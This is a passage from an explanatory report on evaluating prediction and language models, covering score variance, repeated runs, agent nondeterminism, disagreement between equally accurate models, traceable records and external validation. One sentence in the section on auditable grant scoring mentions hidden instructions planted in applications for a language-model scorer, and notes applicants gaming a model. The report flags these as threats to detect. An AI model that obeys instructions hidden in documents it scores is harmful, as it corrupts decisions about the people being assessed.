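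The uncertainty differs because the choice of benchmark questions adds uncertainty only to the estimate of generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model may really be better on the benchmark's questions, but the evidence may be too weak to conclude that it is better on other questions.

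In sensitive domains, claims are nearly always about generalized accuracy, because a hospital wants to know about its future patients, not those in the test set. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a driving theory test with published questions as an exception. Generalizing from the test questions to all similar questions also requires a representative test set.

### The variance of an average score

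Suppose a test has n items and the model answers each one K times. On item i, the model has a long-run success rate pᵢ, which is the share of answers it would get right if it answered that item endlessly. Two quantities describe the variation:

- B is the variance between items, or how much pᵢ differs from one item to another.
- W is the variance within items, or how much single answers to the same item vary. For answers that are right or wrong, it is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

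Averaging K independent answers divides their variance by K, so an item's average score varies around pᵢ with a variance of W/K on average. If the evaluator drew the items at random, pᵢ also varies, with variance B. The total for one item is B + W/K, and averaging n independent items divides this by n:

Variance for generalized accuracy = B/n + W/(nK)

For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so each pᵢ is a constant and B drops out:

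Variance for benchmark accuracy = W/(nK)

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) derives the formula for a random sample of questions in the same way. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and an approximate 95% interval is the average score ± 1.96 standard errors.

For example, a test might have 500 items, with B = 0.10 and W = 0.06. For right-or-wrong answers, B + W equals p(1 − p), where p is the overall accuracy, so these values fit a model that is right 80% of the time. With one run, the variance for generalized accuracy is 0.10/500 + 0.06/500 = 0.00032, which gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. With five runs, the variance is 0.10/500 + 0.06/2,500 = 0.000224, and the standard error falls to 1.5 points.

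| Runs per item | Standard error, generalized accuracy | Standard error, benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |
| No limit | 1.4 points | 0 |

After five runs, the 95% interval is about 77–83% for generalized accuracy and 79–81% for benchmark accuracy. More runs on the same 500 items can make the benchmark figure as precise as needed, but the standard error for generalized accuracy never falls below 1.4 points. Testing 2,500 items once takes as many answers as testing 500 items five times, but reduces the standard error for generalized accuracy from 1.5 points to 0.8. Adding new items is therefore better than repeating runs, unless labelling them costs much more than running the model.

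A conventional classifier that always gives the same prediction for the same input has W = 0. The formula then reduces to p(1 − p)/n, which is also used to calculate the interval for sensitivity in a random sample.

To estimate W, the variance between runs on the same item, the evaluator calculates the variance of each item's scores across K runs, dividing by K − 1, and averages these variances over all items. The variance of the items' average scores estimates B + W/K, where B is the variance between items' expected scores, so subtracting the estimate of W/K estimates B. This requires at least two runs, because a single run gives an estimate only of B + W.

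Treating all 2,500 answers from five runs as independent makes the interval too narrow, giving 0.8 points instead of 1.5. Treating related items as independent causes the same error. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. Hourly predictions for the same hospital patient are also related, so the evaluator should treat the patient, not the hour, as the independent unit.

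The formula applies to averages such as accuracy, but not directly to AUROC. An evaluator can instead use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from the tested patients, allowing the same patient to be drawn more than once, and recalculates the AUROC each time. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate interval.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to eliminate W. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. B is then 1/12 and W is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. W falls to zero but B rises to 1/4, so their sum is unchanged and repeated runs can no longer reduce it. If people will use the model at a higher temperature,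 testing it at zero also means testing a different system.

### Planning the number of cases and runs

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside evaluators of language models similar advice. It warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, and recommends running each item several times, calculating in advance how many items the test needs, and reporting the uncertainty. It covers existing automated tests and leaves the interpretation of results to other guidance.

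The document also recommends trying out prompts on separate items and suggests, as a starting point, keeping only 20–30% of the items for the final test. Separating the items prevents leakage from tuning on test data, but the smaller test set makes the result less precise. If an evaluator with the 500 items above kept 125 for the final test, the standard error from one run would double to 3.6 points. An evaluator with a small benchmark may do better to choose one sensible prompt in advance and test it on all the items.

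Comparing two models requires an interval for the difference between their scores. If each score has a standard error of 1.8 points and the models answered different questions, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or 2.5 points. If they answered the same questions, many of the same ones were probably hard for both, and the evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.8 points. A four-point lead would then be statistically significant with this pairing but not without it.

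Wang shows how much this can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models that are right about half the time, a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant if the evaluator ignores the pairing and runs each problem once. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repeated runs help more here than in the table above because pairing removes much of the variation between problems and leaves mainly the variation between runs.

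### How much AI agents vary

Repeated runs of an agent have more opportunities to diverge, since each action affects what the agent sees next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests to check the agent's solution. They paired each of three models with each of two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions, and ran every pair at its recommended temperature and at zero. Ten runs of each of the 12 configurations produced 60,000 attempts.

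The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores more stable, and it lowered the share of problems the agent DeepSWE-preview solved from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4%.

Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, an agent wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. One run searched a single file and put its correction in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

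To calculate how many runs a comparison needs, let σ be the standard deviation between runs and δ the difference that the evaluator wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs per agent is:

Runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

For σ = 1.5 points and δ = 2 points this is 8.8, which rounds up to nine. The results from Bjarnason and colleagues for the smallest, median and largest σ are:

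| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

These numbers apply only to benchmark accuracy, that is, to which agent is better on the same 500 problems. If B is 0.10 for both agents and their per-problem success rates have a correlation of 0.5, the choice of problems adds a standard error of 1.4 percentage points to the difference, however many runs the evaluator makes. Reliably detecting a two-point difference on all problems of this kind would take nearly 2,000 problems.

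Testing on more problems from the same benchmark is not always enough to rank models reliably. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed 29,923 results from nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. It separates lasting differences between models from effects that depend on the benchmark or on how well a model suits a scaffold. These effects can change the ranking even if the models' average performance stays the same. An organisation choosing an agent should therefore test it with the scaffold it will use.

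The three models date from 2025 and solved between about a sixth and two-thirds of the problems. Results for an agent that solves nearly all of them would probably vary less, because W is largest when success and failure are equally likely and approaches zero as success becomes certain.

### Stable averages and unstable predictions

A precise average can hide large variation in individual cases. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time. One always gets the same 80% of cases right, so W is zero and B is 0.16. The other has an 80% chance of being right on every case, so W is 0.16 and B is zero. A single run gives both about the same score. But staff could learn to check the kinds of case that the first model gets wrong, whereas the second model's errors could occur in any case. Researchers at Princeton University make this point about agents and recommend reporting how results vary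 on each task. They found that models released from early 2024 to late 2025 became steadily more accurate but only slightly more reliable.

NIST describes a real case in which a group of models scored about 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, the models answered the same question more consistently from run to run than they did on the logic questions, but their success varied more from one question to another.

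Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, found that a model's answers can also change while its score stays the same. They studied LLaDA, a language model that fills in the words of a text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. On the WinoGrande question set, its accuracy was practically the same on every GPU setup they tried, but any two setups gave different answers to 0.6% of the questions on average. At that rate, about 60 of 10,000 patients would get a different result. Changing the batch size had a much larger effect. On another question set, PIQA, the answers differed on 12.4% of the questions, although accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points.

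### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

Training a model again can have the same effect on individuals as running it again. Suppose a lender trains two credit models on the same data with different seeds, and each makes the right prediction for 900 of 1,000 test applicants. The models could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 200 applicants. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites research showing that independently trained models disagree about as often as each is wrong. At that rate, the lender's models would disagree on 100 applicants. Each model would be right on 50 of these, and both would be wrong on another 50.

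If one of the 100 applicants asks why the lender refused the loan, the lender can say that its model is accurate and treats identical applications identically. It can't say that the data required a refusal, because an equally accurate model trained on the same data would have approved the loan. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), who call this a "crisis of justifiability". The applicant may have grounds to contest the decision but can't know this, because only the lender can train the second model.

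An evaluator can look for such cases by training, say, 20 versions of the model. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes several ways to measure how much models disagree about one person, including the share of pairs of models that disagree and the range of predicted risks. If 13 versions would approve an applicant and seven would refuse, 91 of the 190 pairs (48%) disagree. The evaluator can report for how many test applicants disagreement is high, and whether those applicants come mostly from one group.

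*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that many models can fit the same data equally well and still agree about most people, so the disagreement may be far less severe than a worst-case calculation suggests. Loan officers also disagree about borderline applicants, and any threshold will separate people whose risks are almost the same. Agreement doesn't make a prediction right, since both models misjudge the same 50 applicants. But a lender that knows a refusal depends on the seed has little reason to insist on it.

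The lender can average the predictions of many versions, which makes the result depend less on any one seed. It can also use a method that brings two models closer together, such as Reconcile. In experiments with this method, *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) found that pairs of models came to agree on almost all their predictions. A third option, suggested by the recidivism study, is to resolve ambiguous cases in favour of the applicant. The lender would then approve some applicants who will default, and it can estimate the cost from the disputed cases in its test set.

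A lender could also send disputed applications to a human, but the human may just follow the score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in college admissions that randomly assigned each reviewer to see scores from one of two equally accurate models. A lender could check for this problem by doing the same and comparing the final decisions to see how often the choice of model changed them.

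### Whether exact repeatability is worth its cost

An evaluator can repeat a conventional classifier's test exactly with very little work. The evaluator saves the finished model, records the seeds and settings, fixes the software version and runs the model again.

Making runs exactly repeatable takes more computing resources for a language model. Thinking Machines Lab's original method, which keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size, made the model 61.5% slower. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34%, so three exact runs take roughly as long as four ordinary ones. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the method as poorly suited to services with many users, and reports that most exact runs are for debugging and verification. FP32 also nearly eliminates the variation, but a model stored in FP32 takes twice as much memory as one stored in a 16-bit format. Yuan and colleagues avoid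 the extra memory by storing the model in 16 bits and doing only the calculations in 32.

The results may still change if the model is moved to another type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that gives identical results across GPU types. An outside evaluator can use such methods only if it runs the model itself or the vendor offers them. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes the dependence on batches as a problem in ordinary use.

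Exact repeatability is most useful for examining a single decision. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an applicant's postcode affected a refusal. The auditor changes the postcode, reruns the model, and gets an approval. If the model's answers also vary with the batch, the approval may have had nothing to do with the postcode. Running both versions many times would also settle the question, but if the model is exactly repeatable, one comparison is enough.

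Exact repeatability is much less useful for estimating accuracy. In the example with 500 items, one exactly repeatable run still has a standard error of 1.8 points for generalized accuracy, and every repetition will give the same lucky or unlucky score. The money would be better spent on additional cases or ordinary runs. Yuan and colleagues likewise recommend that evaluators with enough budget make several runs at a temperature above zero and report error bars, and that those who make a single run at temperature zero use FP32.

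*Stochastic CHAOS* rejects deterministic inference altogether because it considers variability essential to these models. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points at temperature zero, which gives this view some support, but the loss is a reason to avoid temperature zero rather than exact repeatability. The LMSYS software can repeat random draws exactly given the same seed, so an evaluator can keep the recommended temperature, use a different seed for each run, and still repeat any run.

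## Recording the evaluation so that every number can be traced

During the test, the evaluator needs to keep a record that connects each published figure to the evidence for it. Without one, even a team that tested carefully may be unable to say a year later which run produced the figure in its report. By then, a laboratory may have corrected some diagnoses, a vendor may have replaced the model, or a colleague may have overwritten a file.

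### One figure followed backwards

Suppose the clinic that tested its model on 1,000 people reports that the model detects 70% of people with the disease. A reader who doubts this figure can trace it back through seven links if the clinic recorded the right details at each one.

| Link | In the clinic's report | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "Detects 70% of people with the disease" | The table and row that the figure comes from |
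| Table | 21 of 30 true cases flagged | Both counts, the threshold, any weights, the interval |
| Metric code | The script that counted the 21 and the 30 | Exact version of the script and of the software it uses |
| Predictions | A file with one row per person | Case number, unrounded risk, label, group |
| Model | The finished model | Hash of the model file, or the vendor's exact version name; all settings |
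| Test data | 1,000 of the 1,062 people invited | Hash of the file, dates, how people were chosen, every exclusion |
| Labels | A laboratory test for the disease | Method, who judged the results, whether they knew the model's prediction, later corrections |

A reader who doesn't know the threshold or the sampling weights may calculate a different number from the same predictions. Correcting the labels can also change the result. If the laboratory later finds that two of the nine people the clinic's model missed never had the disease, sensitivity rises from 21/30 (70%) to 21/28 (75%). Each figure is correct for its own version of the test data.

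The file of predictions is the most useful single item because anyone can use it to recalculate sensitivity, PPV, AUROC and calibration, overall and by group, without running the model.

### Hashes, version control and provenance records

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. The hash of a file containing only the character 0 begins with 5feceb66, and the hash of a file containing only the character 1 begins with 6b86b273. Changing a single label in a file of 1,000 people also changes the hash completely. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a reader who has the file and the published hash can confirm within seconds that the evaluator used that file.

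A hash doesn't show when someone made a file, or whether its contents are true. A dishonest evaluator could alter the predictions and record a new hash. The clinic can guard against suspicion of this by giving its hashes to an outside body, such as a public registry, as soon as each file is final. It can do the same with the plan before anyone opens the test set.

Definitions can also change unnoticed. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a format for recording tests of AI agents. The format records a version number and SHA-256 hash for each of its 41 groups of definitions, so if someone changes what counts as a failure, the hash changes too. A hospital could version and hash its definition of sepsis in the same way.

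Version control software, such as Git, keeps every saved version of a program along with who changed it and when. Git gives each version an identifier calculated from its contents and the previous version's identifier, so altering an old version changes every later identifier. The record should contain this identifier rather than a name like "latest", which may refer to different code next month. Large data files are usually stored separately, with only their hashes kept alongside the code.

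A provenance record states which inputs each step of the evaluation used, what the step produced, and who ran it. Without one, an auditor who finds three files of predictions, each with a valid hash, can't tell which one the published table came from. PROV, from the web standards body W3C, is a general format for such records. The easiest way to keep a provenance record is to have a single script run the whole evaluation and record the hash of every file it reads or creates.

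### A sample record

The clinic's record for its one figure could look like this. The entries are invented, and the hashes are shortened to eight characters.

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Figure | Sensitivity 70.0% (21 of 30), 95% interval 54–86% |
| Plan | Version 1.2, deposited with registry 12 January 2026, hash 9f31c07a |
| Invited | 1,062 people, 2 February to 30 April 2026 |
| Exclusions | 41 declined, 21 blood samples spoiled, none removed after scoring |
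| Labels | Laboratory test within 14 days; staff did not see the model's predictions |
| Test data | Version 3, locked 18 May 2026, hash c2e8405d; two labels corrected since version 2 |
| Model | Version 2.4.1, hash 07b6d91e |
| Settings | Flag at a risk of 10% or above; random seed 11 |
| Code | Git version 5d20ea83; list of software versions, hash b81f6620 |
| Runs | Run 1, 20 May 2026, stopped by a disk error before any score; run 2, 20 May 2026, reported |
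| Predictions | 1,000 rows, hash e4417bc3 |
| Responsible | Name of the person who ran the test and of the person who checked it |

Readers can use the recorded exclusions to estimate how much the missing people could change the model's sensitivity. At a prevalence of 3%, the 62 people without a result would include about two with the disease. If the model had missed both, its sensitivity would be 21/32, or 66%. The list of runs shows that the clinic didn't run the test several times and keep the best result.

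For a language model, the settings should also include the exact prompt, the temperature, the maximum answer length and the number of runs, since repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero.

### What evaluators publish in practice

Few public results come with this much information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects published test results for language models and automatically checks what each report includes. In June 2026 the system contained about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

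The first task was to establish what each score referred to. A claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", for example, leads back to its accuracy on one part of a set called MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The system treats each combination of model, benchmark and metric as one entry. The main results were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Entries lacking at least one basic setting | 48,698 of 50,461 (96.5%) |
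| Pairs of model and benchmark reported by one party only | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| Metric groups with several reporting organisations whose scores differed by more than the 5% threshold | 94 of 181 (51.9%) |
| Median share of 28 documentation fields filled in per benchmark | 10.7% |

Most entries needed to report only two basic settings, the maximum length of an answer and the temperature. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% of entries and the temperature from 93.9%. Tests of AI agents also needed an evaluation plan and the limits placed on the agent, but no entry had either. For the 180 pairs that both the developer and an outsider reported, the developers' reports contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' reports contained 16.6% of them on average.

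The 96.5% is good evidence that readers usually can't repeat a test from these public records, but it doesn't show that the evaluators kept no records. The system depends on what volunteers contribute and programs collect, so a setting mentioned only in an appendix may count as missing. The remaining 3.5% may not be repeatable either, because the check ignores random seeds and hardware. A result from a single party may be correct, but readers have no second result to compare it with.

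The 51.9% refers to only 181 groups of scores. Among all the pairs of model and benchmark that several parties had reported, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the threshold. The threshold is the same for every benchmark and is not adjusted for chance. On a 30-question test, two more correct answers raise the score by 6.7 points.

Some differences between reported scores are much too large to be due to chance. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, but the standard error on 500 questions is only 1.6 points at 85% accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, one organisation reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their system can confuse items with ambiguous names. The system also covers only language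 models, so it provides no evidence about other applications such as credit scoring.

Medical prediction research has similar gaps. Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026), in *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, examined 3,967 open-access studies that cited TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for prediction models, or its successor TRIPOD+AI. Only 12.2% shared their code, although the share had risen to 15.8% by 2025. Of the 380 collections of code that the team could download and inspect, about 80% had a file of instructions, but only 21.6% (about 82, or 2% of all the studies) fixed the versions of the software they needed. Without fixed versions, the same code may give a different result or fail to run after an update.

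A language model did most of the sorting in this review. Its classifications closely matched those of human reviewers on simple matters, such as whether instructions existed, but matched less well on whether the documentation was adequate. Studies that cite a reporting guideline are probably more careful than average, so code sharing may be rarer among studies that don't cite one.

### Reporting checklists

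*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a study of a clinical prediction model should report, whether the model uses machine learning or older statistical methods. The list replaces the 2015 TRIPOD checklist and includes an item on code availability. It doesn't cover how to organise or document the code, so researchers are preparing an extension called TRIPOD-Code.

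REFORMS (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023, *reforms*) is a checklist of 32 items in eight groups for any science that uses machine-learning results as evidence. Five items concern reproduction: the exact dataset, the exact version of the code, the computing equipment, instructions, and a script that produces every reported result. Others cover the source of the labels, the reasons for exclusions, and an argument that the data represent the population the claim is about. The items match most of the seven links above, but none specifically covers a file of predictions.

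Researchers often leave out much of what the checklists require. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) assessed 53 studies that predicted how covid-19 patients would fare. On average, the machine-learning studies met 28.4% of the TRIPOD+AI items, and the conventional ones met 38.1% of the older TRIPOD items. An item counted as met only if the study reported every part of it.

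All 53 studies appeared between 2020 and 2023, before TRIPOD+AI existed, so these figures don't show that researchers ignored it. The two percentages also come from different checklists, so the gap between them doesn't prove that machine-learning researchers report less. A review of 28 studies in cancer care, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, found average adherence to TRIPOD+AI of 60%. Differences in how strictly the studies were scored may explain some of the gap between this figure and the covid-19 figure.

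Some evidence suggests that checklists change what researchers do. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included code and data in 2018. After the conference introduced a checklist in 2019, over 75% did, although sharing was still optional. In the review by Sounack and colleagues, 29.7% of the studies from 2025 that cited TRIPOD+AI shared code, compared with 11.8% of those that cited only the older TRIPOD. Neither comparison is an experiment, so the differences may have other causes. Sharing was becoming more common anyway, and researchers who cite the newer guideline may work in fields where sharing is normal.

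Depositing data is much more reliable than promising to share it later. Kapoor and colleagues cite a survey of 1,792 papers whose authors had offered to share their data on request. When asked, 93% didn't provide it.

### Rerunning the old code or implementing the test anew

An outsider who has the code and data can check a reported number by running the code again. If the result is the same, the number came from those files. Even this check can take a long time. Kapoor and colleagues describe how the editors of a special journal issue spent 13 months trying to reproduce 12 papers that all used one dataset. They succeeded with seven, and even installing the right software versions was often difficult.

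Rerunning code also repeats its mistakes. The civil-war model with an AUROC of 0.94 would score 0.94 again, because the leakage is part of the procedure. Someone who writes new code from a description of the test won't copy a programming error, and may notice a step that makes no sense. But if the new code gives a different result, it is hard to tell whether the original code, the new code or the description is wrong.

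*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) presents a format for describing an evaluation precisely enough for a program to use the description. Each file specifies the input data, the required form of the output, the metrics and, where relevant, the model and computing environment. The problem and the solution can be in separate files. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, the problem file gives the location of the questions, requires each answer to be A, B, C or D, and specifies accuracy as the metric. A solution file names one model and gives its scores.

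Benjelloun and colleagues tested the format on five benchmark papers from NeurIPS 2025:

1. An AI agent read each paper and wrote a Croissant Tasks file, which captured 97.4% of the required fields on average.
2. An agent with access to the file but not the paper wrote code for the evaluation from scratch. For comparison, an agent also did this from the paper alone. Neither could look at the original code, and each could get up to three hints from a human.
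3. Human experts checked how many of the metrics each agent had programmed correctly.

Across the five benchmarks, the agents programmed an average of 97.1% of the metrics correctly from the file and 90% from the paper. On four of the benchmarks, they got every metric right either way. The whole difference came from NOVA, a test on brain scans, where the agent programmed 12 of 14 metrics correctly from the file and 7 from the paper. This shows that the method can work, but not that the files are generally better than papers.

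Correctly programmed metrics didn't always reproduce the published scores. The NOVA paper reported 5.3% for one metric, but the agents got 87% working from the file and 89% working from the paper. They had tested a newer version of the model, but Benjelloun and colleagues also mention possible errors in the original script and unclear test conditions. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without the original predictions.

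On a benchmark of reasoning about computer code, the paper's evaluation limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, but the Croissant Tasks file omitted this limit. The model scored 80.2% when the agent working from the paper applied the limit, and 94.6% when the agent working from the file used the vendor's default. Benjelloun and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the limit. The model's hidden reasoning probably used up the allowed tokens, and 15 of 489 answers were invalid with the limit and none without it. Maximum answer length was also missing from 95.6% of the entries in Evaluation Cards.

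An outsider should usually start by recalculating the metric from the saved predictions, which is the easiest check. If the result matches, the next step is to run the model again on the test data. Writing new code is worth the effort when an important decision depends on the result, or when the old code no longer runs. Benjelloun and colleagues call checking a result with new code "conceptual reproducibility", but in this report it counts as an attempt at replication.

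### When the data or the model must stay secret

Hospitals can't publish patient records, and vendors rarely publish their models. An evaluator can still let outsiders check part of the chain.

| What stays secret | What the evaluator can publish | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Code, artificial data with a similar structure, and predictions with labels if they identify nobody | That the code runs and that the metric follows from the predictions |
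| The model | Predictions and a hash of the model file | The metric, and whether a later auditor received the same model |
| Both | Hashes and a signed score from protected hardware | That a particular model and test file produced the score |

A digital signature is a code that someone uses a private key to create from a file. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The signer could still have signed a false score, which is the reason for using protected hardware.

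A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates, so that not even the computer's operator can read or alter what happens inside. Remote attestation is a way to check from outside what is running there:

1. The auditor sends a new random number.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the program and settings loaded into the protected area.
3. The processor signs this hash and the random number with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
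4. The auditor checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the approved program, and confirms that the random number is the one just sent, which rules out an old report.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes using this for a research funder that scores applications with a language model. The funder wants to keep the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write for the model instead of for scientific merit. For each application, the protected area would produce a signed and dated record containing the score and hashes of the input, the model and the scoring rules. An auditor could then confirm that the approved model processed the right input and that nobody changed the score afterwards. Bicakci stresses that the record doesn't prove that the score was fair or scientifically correct.

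The same method can protect a benchmark. The vendor loads its model into the protected area, the evaluator loads the test data, and only the signed score comes out. Both still have to trust the hardware manufacturer. Ansari (2026) adds in *Beyond Training* that a company could subvert attestation or lie about which model it is running. A hospital that relies on an attested score should therefore check that the model the vendor supplies has the attested hash.

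A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was performed correctly, without revealing the model or the data and without requiring trust in the hardware. Researchers have produced such proofs for some neural networks, but Bicakci considers them far too slow for large language models. Calculating directly on encrypted data is also impractical for these models, by several orders of magnitude. Even simpler protections against tampering are rare. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works related to recording what AI agents do and found little mention of tamper-evident or attested records.

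### The log behind one prediction

A record of the evaluation doesn't help someone who wants to challenge a single decision. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to choose claims for investigation, and it gives one claimant a fraud risk of 14%, above the threshold of 10%. To contest this, the claimant or an appeal body needs a log with:

- every input value as the model received it, with its source and date
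- the model version, settings and threshold in force at the time
- the predicted risk and the time of the prediction
- what the official saw, what the official decided, and any reasons given
- later corrections to the inputs

The log might show that the model counted one job twice because two databases spelled the employer's name differently. If the office keeps old versions of the model, a reviewer could remove the duplicate and rerun the same version. If the risk drops to 6%, the claimant has a specific error to point to.

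Hashes can also help the person affected. In Bicakci's design, the funder stores a hash of the application as it arrived, so an applicant who kept a copy can hash it and confirm that the funder received the same file. The funder also stores a hash of the cleaned text that the model will read, along with a list of anything suspicious, such as hidden instructions to the model.

A log can show that a value influenced a prediction, but not whether the value was a good reason for that prediction. Wang and colleagues make this distinction for AI agents, which may act on a false item in their memory. If the benefits model gave the claimant a higher risk because of a postcode, the log would show this, but the appeal body would still have to decide whether the postcode was relevant.

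These logs create a privacy risk. Ansari notes that monitoring each use of a model affects users' privacy directly, while monitoring its training doesn't. In a hospital with 300 patients, a sepsis model that scores every patient every 15 minutes would produce 28,800 predictions a day, or about 10.5 million a year. Each log entry contains health data that someone could steal or use for another purpose. Logging only the alerts would reduce the risk, but patients whom the model wrongly failed to flag would have no evidence of the error.

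The hospital can store a reference to each value in the medical record instead of a copy, as long as the record system keeps old values. It can also restrict access, log who reads the entries, and delete them when the period for complaints ends. Replacing patients' identity numbers with plain hashes gives little protection, because a ten-digit number has only ten billion possible values and a graphics card can hash them all within seconds. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret key, prevents this if the hospital stores the key separately.

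Deleting a person's data can make an evaluation harder to trace. If the clinic deletes someone's row from the test data at their request, the file's hash no longer matches the published one. The clinic can prepare for this by adding a long random number to each row, hashing every row separately, and publishing a hash of the list of row hashes. After a deletion, it keeps only the row's hash. Outsiders can still verify the other 999 rows, but they can no longer recalculate the exact result. If the deleted person was one of the 21 flagged cases, outsiders would get 20/29, or 69%, instead of 70%.

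### Complete records of flawed evaluations

An outsider could check every hash in the clinic's record, rerun the model and get exactly 70%, but the figure would still be no use to family doctors if the clinic had tested the wrong population. Better records would not have corrected the care-programme algorithm either, because an auditor could have traced every score back to accurate bills without noticing that cost was a poor measure of health.

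Bousetouane gives a similar warning about the records that *EIO-Agents* produces. A finding in them counts as "proven" only if a program or an identified person decided it based on suitable evidence, but the program's check or the stored evidence may be wrong.

A team can also keep perfect records but publish only those of its best-scoring model. Every link in the published records will then be sound, but the score will still be too high. Outsiders can detect this only if the team has to log each run before seeing its score, for example in the registry that holds the plan.

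Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present complete documentation as proof of a good evaluation. A careless test with full records may look better than a careful one with few. But records make mistakes easier to find. Kapoor and Narayanan could correct the civil-war results because the original researchers had shared their code and data.

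## Testing again at new sites and after release

A careful test with full records still describes only the patients of one place and period. Another hospital may treat sicker people or order blood tests later, and the first hospital will itself change. Organisations can test a finished model again in four ways:

| Test | What the evaluator does | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
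| External validation | Scores the model on data from another place, period or group | Whether performance carries over | Performance at the next site |
| Local validation | Scores it on past records from the site that will use it | Local error rates and a suitable threshold | Faults in the live data |
| Silent running | Lets it make predictions about current cases without showing them to staff | Late or missing data, the number of alerts, error rates free of the model's influence | How staff respond, and whether anyone benefits |
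| Monitoring | Keeps measuring after staff start using the predictions | Changes over time | What would have happened without the model |

Local validation is also external validation if the site supplied none of the development data. Local validation can miss problems that silent running exposes, such as leakage from an archive that files a laboratory result under the time a nurse took the sample instead of the time the result arrived.

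*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that silent running, or "shadow mode", also exposes the model to the real mix of cases and varying image quality. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British health service that first ran a program for reading chest X-rays this way, then used the results to choose the program's settings and prepare the safety documents.

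### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside studies with 922,754 patients and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). The studies' 11 results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. But nine came from one hospital network and two from the University of Michigan, so the pooled figure covers only two health systems.

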